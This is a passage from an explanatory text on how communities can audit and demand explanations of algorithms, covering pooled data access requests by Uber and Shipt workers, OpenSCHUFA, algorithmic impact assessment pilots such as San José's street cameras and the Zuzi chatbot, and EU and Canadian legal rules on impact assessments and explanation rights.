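| The whole collection | Does Wikipedia have few biographies of women doctors? | Add biographies |
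| The 100 pages picked first | Does the keyword program leave these women out? | Change the first stage |
| MonoT5's scores | Does the model rank them too low? | Change the model |

If the keyword program left the women out, improving MonoT5 would not help, because it can only reorder the pages it receives. Participants who saw only the top ten results could not have told whether the keyword program had left the women out or MonoT5 had ranked them too low.

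The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, describes six ways to audit an online platform, each suited to different questions. In a code audit, auditors have direct access to the program, so they can look for the cause of its results instead of guessing. This may not be enough, because if the program learned its rule from data, they also have to study those data.

Claimants in district A are worse off than any of these auditors because they can't send test cases to the fraud model, whereas anyone could upload a picture to Twitter or ask ChatGPT a question. The claimants would have to start with the letters they already have, much as Uber drivers used their own records to audit their pay.

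The residents might still doubt the result if an official body tested the model for them. In the Apple Card case, after about a year and a half, the regulator found no illegal discrimination against women and blamed how the companies had managed the launch. Many users were unconvinced. One journalist objected that the investigation fell far short of current auditing standards and that outside researchers had never had access to the model or its data. The residents could avoid some of this doubt by choosing the auditor themselves and agreeing with the office beforehand which figures the auditor may publish.

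## What can people learn by pooling their own records?

Claimants who cannot test the fraud model can still ask the welfare office what it has on file about them. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in the EU and the UK a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. A request for this copy is called a data subject access request. The reply can include scores and categories that the organisation assigned to the person, which outsiders never see when they send test cases to a system.

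One claimant's file might show when she moved and when the model flagged her. Several hundred claimants could request their files and give the replies to someone they trust. An analyst could then enter each person as a row in one table and count how often the model flagged people in each district. Unlike a collection of investigation letters, the table can include people the model never flagged. According to *Access Denied* (2025), secrecy keeps researchers, journalists and campaigners from getting even basic information about many systems, let alone records of individuals. Access requests offer a way around this secrecy because people can request their own records.

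### How many records are enough?

Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants in one group and 20% in another. A single refused applicant cannot detect the difference, and 20 applicants from each group could easily miss it. In samples of that size, the group with the lower refusal rate would have at least as many refusals as the other about 29% of the time.

Statisticians usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

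n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 30% and 20%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people in each group. Detecting 25% against 20% would take about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The residents of district A need far fewer. The gap between their flag rate and district B's is about 20 percentage points, so a little over 50 innocent claimants from each district would probably be enough.

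The formula assumes that the analyst picks people at random, but these projects rely on volunteers. Suppose the lender really refuses 20% of both groups, and refused applicants in the first group are twice as likely to volunteer as approved ones. The first group would then have 40 refused volunteers for every 80 approved ones, so its refusal rate would look like 33%. Recruiting more people in the same way would only make the false difference look more certain.

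### How Uber drivers pooled their trips

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses access requests to audit what Uber pays its drivers in Britain. Uber originally set fares by time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by the summer it had done so across the rest of the UK. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and banned them from asking. One driver who had asked learned that his passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

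The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers signed affidavits that let it request and receive their data on their behalf. *Amplifying Privacy* (2021) also suggests using delegated requests to expand this kind of research. In all, 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, which needed a lot of cleaning before anyone could interpret them.

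A researcher and a union organiser then showed draft charts to 15 drivers and asked what they thought. The drivers wanted to see whether pay was falling, partly to decide whether to stay with Uber. They suspected that Uber was keeping more than 25%, that it offered fewer jobs to people who turned jobs down, and that an influx of new recruits was making everyone wait longer. The researchers chose their measures to check these suspicions. After some confusion, most of the drivers valued a chart that showed hourly pay under two definitions of working time, and they called one of its lines "the real line".

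### Which hours count as work?

Uber counts a driver as working from when he accepts a job until he drops off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. A driver who logs in for ten hours, spends six of them on jobs and earns £180 makes £30 an hour by Uber's definition and £18 by the tribunal's. For 2020 to 2024, Binns and colleagues found that drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and other costs.

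The hourly pay figures below are adjusted for inflation and compare the years before and after dynamic pricing began. The figures for Uber's share compare its earlier fixed commission with what it has kept from trips since the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
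| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

How much drivers' hourly pay appears to have fallen depends on who decides which hours count as work. The fall was 14% by the tribunal's definition, which includes waiting between jobs, but only 3% by Uber's, so most of it came from longer waits. Dividing one rate by the other suggests that drivers had jobs for roughly 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

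### How a stable average can hide a change

Uber's files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by their recorded times. Before dynamic pricing, Uber's share was the same on every trip. Afterwards it ranged from more than half the fare to a loss on trips where Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, but only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare.

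Uber also took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. A company can therefore truthfully report a stable average percentage while keeping more of the money.

Between January 2020 and February 2022, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour of driving after paying the driver. Between March 2023 and October 2024, it kept £11.70, which is 38% more. Dynamic pricing probably explains less of this increase than it seems to, because the earlier period includes 2020, when Uber still charged 20%, and Binns and colleagues mention no adjustment for inflation in this comparison.

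### Winners, losers and guesswork

The records of 114 drivers covered a full year before the change and a full year after it. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, though the published figures show a smaller one (£1.45 against £3.14), perhaps because only the figures for the whole sample are adjusted for inflation.

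A chart in the paper shows the two groups earning about the same before dynamic pricing and moving apart afterwards. This is weak evidence of growing inequality, because grouping drivers by whether their pay rose or fell would itself make the lines separate. The 93 to 21 split between losses and gains is more informative, because it would not be so uneven if pay had merely fluctuated. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience, but drivers whose pay held up had accepted somewhat more of the jobs they were offered.

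Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and used them to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' old knowledge had become much less useful.

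Their other results make this doubtful. A model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 when predicting pay in 2024, and one trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, so old patterns sometimes still predicted pay well. A score of −54 may partly reflect changes in what Uber's files recorded. Trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well (0.89), which suggests that drivers could learn the new patterns if Uber kept them unchanged for long enough.

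### Did dynamic pricing cause the losses?

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did not recognise the figures and called some of the claims "totally false". It said drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. Uber also said, according to GPA's *Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm*, that every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage. These replies do not refute the audit, because the researchers also found a stable mean share, and whether a driver earns the living wage depends on whether waiting time counts.

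But a before-and-after comparison of volunteers cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues attribute only some of their findings directly to it, such as the varying share of the fare, which would have been constant under a fixed commission. For pay, waiting and predictability, they accept that passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers may also have changed. The drivers at the session had blamed new recruits, who would have lengthened the waits under the old pricing too. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), makes the stronger claim that dynamic pricing led to the lower earnings.

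It is also unclear when the "before" period ended. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates the first move away from time-and-distance pricing to 2020 and the start of variable commissions in the UK to 2022.

A better test would compare how pay changed in London and in other cities over the months when only London had dynamic pricing. If hourly pay fell by £3 in London and £2 elsewhere, the new pricing would account for about £1 of London's fall, provided that pay would otherwise have changed by the same amount in each city. The researchers could not easily do this because most of their drivers worked in London and Uber had not published the dates for other regions.

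The volunteers were also a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. About 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of private-hire drivers in figures from London's transport regulator, although a 2019 study using Uber's records put the share of Uber drivers under 40 at 52%. Following the same 114 people over time controls for lasting differences between volunteers and other drivers, but it doesn't correct the bias that would arise if drivers signed up because their pay had recently fallen.

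A second analysis, by the consultancy Oxera, used trip data from access requests to estimate damages for a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam. The court summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, reports that 66.7% of the UK drivers in the data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, compared with 82% of the 114 drivers in the first analysis. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers lost income. The claimants commissioned these estimates, and Uber rejects their allegations.

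### A known formula and a secret one

Workers at Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, could draw a firmer conclusion from much less data. Until 2020, Shipt paid them $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. It then switched to a formula it did not publish. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how workers began sending screenshots of their pay to organisers, who copied them into a spreadsheet by hand. The researchers and organisers replaced the manual copying with the Shipt Calculator, a chatbot that read the screenshots and replied with an analysis of the worker's pay. After cleaning the data, they had 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

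Because they knew the old formula, they could work out what it would have paid for every order. One worker received $14.00 for a $187.55 order. The old formula would have paid $5 plus 7.5% of the order, or $19.07, which is $5.07 more. Average pay per order rose under the new formula, but about 41% of the workers had a pay cut, and half of those lost at least 10%. Changes in demand or in the number of workers cannot explain these differences, since each comparison concerns a single order. Such changes could still have affected how many orders people got, which the calculation does not cover. The screenshots also left out the mileage and shopping time that Shipt said the new formula considered, so the workers could not tell why some of them were paid less.

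OpenSCHUFA had more participants but could infer less. In 2018 two German non-profits asked people to request their reports from Schufa, the country's best-known credit-rating agency, and donate them. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), people used the project to send Schufa more than 30,000 requests and donated just over 3,000 reports. Journalists analysed about 2,000 of them. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports that some people had poor scores although Schufa held no negative information about them, such as a record of an unpaid debt. An article in the AI Incident Database adds that scores favoured women, older people and those who moved home less often.

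The banking journal *Kreditwesen* objected that young men are more likely to have unmanageable debts, so a lower score for them might be accurate. The donated reports could not settle this, because they showed how Schufa had rated people but not whether they later repaid their loans. The reports also could not reveal Schufa's scoring formula. A German court, LG Bayreuth (2025), recorded that Schufa treats its algorithm and weights as trade secrets and withholds them even from people who request access to their data.

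| | Uber audit | Shipt Calculator | OpenSCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Files from access requests | Screenshots of pay | Credit reports and a questionnaire |
| People | 258 | 140 | About 2,000 |
| Comparison | Pay before and after the change | Actual pay and what the old formula would have paid | Scores of different people |
| Could show | Falling pay and a varying commission | Who lost on the same orders | Patterns worth investigating |
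| Could not show | How much of the fall dynamic pricing caused | Why some workers lost | Whether low scores were justified |

Schufa introduced a new score in 2026 and says that age, sex and origin play no part in it (Biallo, 2026). The consumer federation vzbv (2026) has since pooled complaints from advice centres, including some from people whose scores dropped sharply although their behaviour had not changed. Complaints like these can identify a problem but cannot show how common it is, because people whose scores rose have no reason to seek advice.

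### Working with the company's own categories

A company designs its records for its own purposes and can change them. In February 2022, the "original fare" field in Uber's files stopped matching what passengers paid, and commission charges disappeared from the files. The researchers therefore had no figures for Uber's share in the year before dynamic pricing. They checked the meaning of such fields with drivers and organisers, and built their own measure of pay that included waiting time.

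Some people never get usable records. Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver in France, told Swissinfo in *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* that Uber had refused his requests or met them only in part. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get replies. Companies could spare drivers this work by giving the data directly to drivers' representatives. Drivers can take screenshots without the company's help, but these contain only what the app displays.

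Pooling records also puts contributors at risk. Trip records can show where a driver went over nearly a decade, and a company might retaliate against someone it recognised. Worker Info Exchange kept the raw files on a dedicated laptop that only one senior staff member could use. The researchers received a version without names and with a code in place of each driver's ID. The Shipt Calculator let workers delete their data, and compared a worker's pay with that of others in the area only if at least ten others had registered there. OpenSCHUFA did not ask for names, birth dates or addresses, which protected donors but made it harder to study how a person's neighbourhood affects their score.

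Pooled records cannot reveal the rule that connects the inputs to the results, however many people contribute. Uber drivers suspect that the algorithm learns how little each of them will accept, and the company's chief executive has told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences". The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* reports that Uber denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour. Records of what drivers earned cannot show who is right, because two drivers seldom make the same trip at the same moment. An auditor would need to see what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, including the offers they refused, and which facts about each driver the algorithm used.

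## What do algorithmic impact assessments tell affected communities?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and how. Organisations usually carry one out before deployment, so it could give a community an explanation while there is still time to change the system. Uber drivers who pool their records, by contrast, are investigating a system that already sets their pay. Whether a community gets an early explanation depends on who takes part in the assessment and whether anyone outside the organisation sees the result.

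### From environmental law to algorithms

Algorithmic impact assessments are modelled on a procedure in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a major project, such as a dam, would affect people's surroundings, and to report the findings in an Environmental Impact Statement. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar procedure for public agencies that use automated decision systems. They acknowledged that the environmental statements had not ended environmental damage, but wrote that the process had made agencies more sensitive to the environment and had informed the public about some very complicated science.

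Under the proposal, an agency would begin the assessment before it bought or adopted a system. It would publish its definition of an automated decision system, describe each system's purpose and reach, assess the possible harm to different communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine the system. The public would then comment. People who thought the agency had concealed a system or assessed it badly could complain to an oversight body or go to court. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

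The definition of an automated system matters to communities because a narrow one can leave out software that affects them. The GDPR, for example, defines profiling as the evaluation of individuals, but some policing software predicts crime by location, so it can affect a whole neighbourhood without profiling anyone who lives there. Reisman and colleagues wanted definitions that would cover such software without requiring agencies to assess tools such as spell-checkers.

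They also wanted assessments of systems that an agency had not paid for. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. An assessment might have let people raise the same objections before the police used the system.

The GDPR already required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data, but it did not require them to publish these assessments or let the public challenge them. Reisman and colleagues considered the right to challenge an assessment essential, warning that without it agencies could complete assessments as a formality and then ignore them.

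### An impact is what somebody decides to measure

Even a careful assessment can miss the harm that people experience. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued this in two 2021 publications, including *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. They call impacts "evaluative constructs" because institutions have to agree on what to count as an impact and how to measure it. With a hiring program, the impact might be a difference between its error rates for men and women, while the harm would be that somebody unfairly misses out on a job.

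In the invented fraud case, the welfare office might define the model's impact as the share of innocent claimants it flags, and report 180 out of 980, or about 18%. This figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the model flags 28.6% of innocent claimants in district A and 8.2% in district B. A breakdown by sex or ethnicity might not show this either. Even a breakdown by district would leave out how an investigation affects a family waiting for its money.

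Metcalf and colleagues also point out that a system can do harm even when it works as its designers intended. Accuracy tests would detect the facial recognition errors that can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not the fear that could keep people away from a protest even if the system never made mistakes.

Metcalf and colleagues therefore want affected people to help decide what an assessment measures. They list ten components of every kind of impact assessment, including the assessors, method, public consultation and redress. They found no algorithmic assessment that handled all ten adequately. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* likewise stresses that the choice of methods, scope and purpose shapes an assessment. Measurement is still useful, because without the district figures, the welfare office could dismiss the residents' complaints as anecdotes.

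### A community-centred assessment, step by step

In May 2023 Data & Society set up the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab to develop assessments that start from the concerns of affected people. This led to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, dated May 2026, which Data & Society produced with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José helps lead. The toolkit is for city staff and others without a large technical team. It recommends starting while staff are still defining the problem, but they can also use it during a pilot, at deployment or in a crisis.

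Under the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, staff first work out whom to invite. They name the system and its technique, such as risk scoring or computer vision, and search for evidence that the technique works less well for some people. They add groups that matter locally or that seldom influence the organisation's decisions about technology, and prioritise at least three. Then they look for unions, charities or advocacy groups that represent these people, preferably ones with full-time staff.

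This procedure is good at finding groups that researchers have already written about. For the fraud model, a search on risk scoring would probably find ethnic minorities and lone mothers, but it would not find people the council had just moved out of their flats. The office would depend on someone who knew about the demolition to identify them. The plan also cannot reach algorithmic groups, because they have no organisation to invite.

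Data & Society's *Start Here*, an earlier guide to the toolkit, defends starting with vulnerable people by comparing AI to pavements. Wheelchair users are the first to notice when a kerb has no ramp, but parents with pushchairs also benefit when one is added. The comparison works for a clearer privacy notice, but less well when groups compete for something scarce, such as places on a training scheme.

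The second step is to explain the system. A first 90-minute session covers AI in general. For the second session, the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Session 2 Run of Show* allots five to seven minutes for staff to explain the problem, the proposed solution, how the technology works and where the organisation will use it. This covers the system's purpose, which lay groups care about, but it is very little time. The Austrian participants had 36 sheets of explanation, and many still struggled with the tasks.

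The plan also does not call for staff to bring figures on how the system treats different groups. According to the toolkit itself, its process does not quantify the changes a system introduces. Nobody can observe those changes directly before deployment, but the welfare office could run its model on past claimants and bring a table of the results to the meeting.

The facilitator then asks for concerns. People get 10 minutes for first reactions, then 15 minutes on each of their hopes for the technology, their worries and their expectations. Their expectations cover how the organisation will use the data, who can see them and how long it will keep them. Asking about hopes can reveal a purpose that residents would support.

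Next, staff search the notes for recurring questions, concerns and personal experiences, and treat these as priorities for further investigation or repair. The session plan includes a final meeting where the groups can correct the analysis. This is the weakest step, because the process doesn't require the organisation to change the system or even explain why it won't.

As a last step, the toolkit recommends that the organisation publish the assessment, share it with the communities that took part, and give the public someone to contact with later questions. It also lists what the process requires, including interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for each partner organisation.

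Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains that by September 2024 the lab had come to think of its work as "impact engagement". The new name is more accurate because the process collects people's expectations of how a system will affect them, and somebody else still has to measure the actual effects.

### San José's cameras

The lab developed its method in three pilots. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes the first, which concerned a trial in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether AI could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove around one council district, and companies used the pictures to train software. The software learned to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles in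 which people might be living.

City officials gave a more benign reason for finding occupied vehicles, which was to know where to send homeless outreach teams, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. At the time, the software recognised lived-in recreational vehicles with about 70% accuracy and lived-in cars only 10% to 15% of the time.

Most of the residents who spoke to the lab worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to penalise people who lived in vehicles. They wanted to know whether the system was meant for enforcement, public safety or help with housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, problems that improving the software would not solve.

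While the assessment was under way in 2024, a front-page story in *The Guardian* made the trial known to a much larger audience and raised many of the same concerns. The public reacted fiercely. The city then said it would reassess the project, and moved its focus from tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety.

Young and Kneese, whose own lab ran the assessment, give the newspaper most of the credit for the change. They conclude that organisations often respond more readily to political backlash and legal liability than to concerns documented in an assessment. But residents had named road safety as a priority during the assessment, so the assessment probably influenced what the city did instead. City staff thought that conducting the assessment in public, or publishing it earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the newspaper's story.

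It is unclear how completely the city changed course. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the AI learned to detect, though this may describe only the original trial. It reports accuracy only for potholes (97%) and debris (88%). StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, which covers the second phase, mentions potholes, dumping and debris but not vehicles.

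Meanwhile, city staff drove every street in autumn 2024 to record oversized and potentially lived-in vehicles, then used the inventory to choose 30 sites for temporary parking restrictions, according to the City of San José's *Oversized and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement*. There is no evidence that this survey used the pilot's AI. Still, the restrictions show that residents had good reason to ask about enforcement, and that an assessment of one piece of software can leave out the policy it belongs to.

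The city held more consultations in 2025, which Arias describes in an article for US Ignite, a non-profit that supports the project. Residents who answered a survey were comfortable with the AI as long as humans oversaw it, but the article also describes a future process in which no human needs to verify what the AI detects. It presents the blurring of faces as a response to residents' privacy concerns, although the city had already promised this in rules that were on the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page by April 2024.

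A greater emphasis on bike lanes is a more convincing example of residents' influence, but the city had aimed its webinars that February at groups such as bicycle clubs and cycling advocates. People who live in their vehicles might well have asked for something else.

### A chatbot for survivors of violence

In South Africa, the lab and the Mozilla Foundation assessed Zuzi, a chatbot based on GPT-4. The non-profit Kwanele, now called Gender Rights in Tech, built it to help survivors of gender-based violence understand the legal system and apply for protection orders, including at night when its staff are unavailable. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two workshops with 27 participants, who included eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors, two police officers, two members of the LGBTIAQ+ community, and Kwanele staff.

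In the first workshop, participants wrote a story about "T", an invented survivor who turns to the chatbot. They discussed what T might ask, what Zuzi should reply, and what could happen if it replied differently. In the second workshop, they tested Zuzi with their own characters and questions. The fiction let survivors draw on their experience without having to tell strangers what had happened to them.

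Participants raised problems that a test of legal accuracy would not cover. An abuser might check a survivor's phone, delete her conversations or notice that she was using the phone more. Zuzi told people not to share personal details but then asked where they were. One participant felt judged by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. Others found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because a survivor may have nobody to trust and may depend on her abuser for money.

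They also asked how Zuzi would recognise a child or someone with suicidal thoughts, and when it would pass a conversation to a human. Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluating LLMs Through a Federated Scenario Writing Approach* explains that Kwanele intended a human to take over in an emergency. Some participants found the chatbot comforting, and one description was "like an older sister with legal knowledge". Others doubted that AI was the right tool for such situations.

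Kwanele mainly wanted comments that would help its developers improve the model. It promised to correct definitions of abuse and consent, review how its chatbot, Zuzi, handled local services, and discuss making location data optional. It made no formal changes during the assessment. BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* reports that Zuzi has since become part of Kwanele's app, but that does not show how many of the promised changes Kwanele made.

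The workshops also left out some of the people at greatest risk. The organisers held the workshops in English and invited people from Kwanele's own network, so they did not hear from rural survivors outside it. They consulted no minors, although many of the scenarios involved children.

### A spiritual adviser for students

The third pilot was with a company that connects customers to psychics and life coaches. The company had developed Zenith, a chatbot with several personalities that offers tarot readings, astrology and advice on relationships and stress. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025), the participants were 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them studying media. They were in the age group the company wanted to attract, and they tested the chatbot in online workshops by trying to expose its weaknesses.

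The students wanted to know who could see their conversations, whether the company might sell them, and what Zenith would do if a user disclosed abuse or self-harm. They worried that people might come to depend on the chatbot and turn to friends or professionals less often. But they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes the question about stored conversations more urgent.

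The company treated the exercise as user testing. It focused on refining the personalities and planned to let users unlock new ones over time so that they would keep coming back. That could increase the dependence that worried the students. The assessment also did not include the company's human psychic advisers, whose work the chatbot might replace.

The assessment still had some use. Zenith's product manager said that colleagues had dismissed common-sense safeguards in the rush to make money, and that documentation from outside researchers was "empowering as leverage in internal discussions". This is one person's account, and the company still prioritized a quick launch. But the account suggests that an assessment can help employees who already share the participants' concerns, even if it never reaches the public.

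Data & Society's *Our Pilots* concludes that, in general, findings have influence when outside pressure, such as news coverage or a legal requirement, supports them. The three cases fit this pattern, though they are few. Only San José faced a public outcry, and it was also the only one to substantially change its plans. The summary also states that participants found risks that technical audits alone would miss. The lab did not run a technical audit alongside the workshops to test this. Still, examining Zuzi's answers would not reveal that an abuser reads the survivor's phone.

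### Two official forms

Governments have begun to make assessments compulsory, usually of a kind that staff can complete at their desks. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. Some answers add to a risk score, for instance if the system's clients are particularly vulnerable or its decisions are hard to reverse. Departments earn points on other questions for precautions, such as testing the data for bias.

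The score puts each system at one of four levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% would start at level III, which covers scores from 51% to 75%, and the deduction would move it down to level II. The system may then decide people's cases without direct human involvement, whereas at level III a human has to make the final decision.

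Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has no score. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of most systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe:

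- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
- which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how they will handle complaints

The deployer then notifies a national regulator of the results, using a standard template. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. That saves work, but a provider would not know about the demolition in district A.

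| | Canada's questionnaire | Article 27 | The 2026 toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming affected groups | Asks about the people the system serves, including whether they are vulnerable | Requires the categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Asks staff to prioritise at least three groups |
| Consulting them | Gives credit for consultation, but the people consulted may be experts or officials | Not required, though the Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives | The main part of the process |
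| Publishing the results | Requires departments to publish the final results | Public authorities register a summary, but banks and insurers do not have to | Recommended |

Under the EU AI Act, public authorities enter summaries of their impact assessments in an EU database. Entries on systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, although the people affected by these systems may have the most at stake.

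A department can comply with assessment rules and still explain little to the people affected. Canada's immigration department published its assessment of the visitor-visa algorithm, but applicants on Reddit still had to guess what officials wanted, partly because the form does not explain officers' own judgement. The EU AI Act takes effect in stages, and Article 27 is too new to have a useful record of compliance.

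Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* criticises conventional assessments for relying on self-reported checklists, which can demonstrate compliance without showing what affected people would experience. This criticism fits both official forms fairly well, though Canada also requires outside experts to review its riskier systems. The forms have one important advantage over the toolkit because organisations have to complete them, whereas neither Kwanele nor the wellness company had to hold a workshop.

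### An explanation or a file?

Suppose the welfare office completes an Article 27 assessment of its fraud model. It lists "benefit claimants" as the affected group and "unnecessary investigation" as the risk, and adds that a caseworker checks every flag and that claimants can complain by letter. This could all be true, and a regulator could at least confirm that the office had considered each heading, but a resident of district A would learn nothing that she did not already know from her own letter.

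The same assessment could serve as an explanation if it included more about her situation. It would need to cover the claimants whom the council had moved, the rates at which the model flags innocent people in both districts, and the office's reasons for treating a recent move as a sign of fraud. Residents would also have to receive it, in words they could follow, before the office committed to the model. They could then ask the office to record council-ordered moves differently, and cite its own figures if it refused.

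San José's rules for its pilot show that plain wording can help. The rules state that the city will not use the data to investigate anyone's immigration status or actively monitor people for law enforcement, but that the police may request stored footage. Many residents would dislike that last provision, but someone who lives in a van can learn the risk from it, and an advocate can oppose a specific sentence.

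An assessment that only a regulator reads can still be useful. It can contain details that would help people cheat or would expose someone like the lone father in district A, and the regulator may have the power to act on it. Reisman and colleagues avoided choosing between expert and public readers by asking agencies for two versions, one detailed enough for outside experts to examine and a non-technical summary for the public. To work as an explanation, the summary should include the objections people raised, including those the organisation rejected and why. Residents who asked the welfare office to stop counting moves would then know whether it had considered their request and, if it refused, which reasons they would have to argue against.

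## Which laws entitle groups to an explanation?

If the welfare office won't explain its reasons, the residents of district A will need a law that compels it to. European law gives individuals substantial rights to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. It gives some rights to workers who have representatives, but very few to benefit claimants as a group.

### What one person can demand

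The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Edwards and Veale doubted in 2018 that the GDPR contained a clear right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does contain such a right.

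The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much the result would have changed if facts about her had been different, might be enough.

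The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, an organisation that makes this argument must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The woman also came close to getting information about other people. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the woman could check the agency's explanation only if she saw a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice left it to the regulator or national court to weigh her interests against those of the other people on the list. A judge could release some comparative data, but only to help her understand and check her own result.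 A flagged claimant in district A might use the ruling to learn that the model had counted her recent move, but she would have a much weaker claim to the flag rates in district B.

She might not get even that far if a caseworker genuinely reviews every flag, since the decision would no longer be solely automated. But organisations cannot easily avoid the rule with a token check, because the Court held in a 2023 case about Schufa, the German credit agency, that a score can itself count as the decision if others rely on it heavily.

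Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that humans make with the help of AI. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including welfare eligibility. People who are significantly affected by a decision and believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Both rights belong to the person the decision is about. A neighbour the model never flagged cannot use them to find out how the model treats the district, and the tenants' union cannot do so in its own name.

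### France makes public bodies publish their rules

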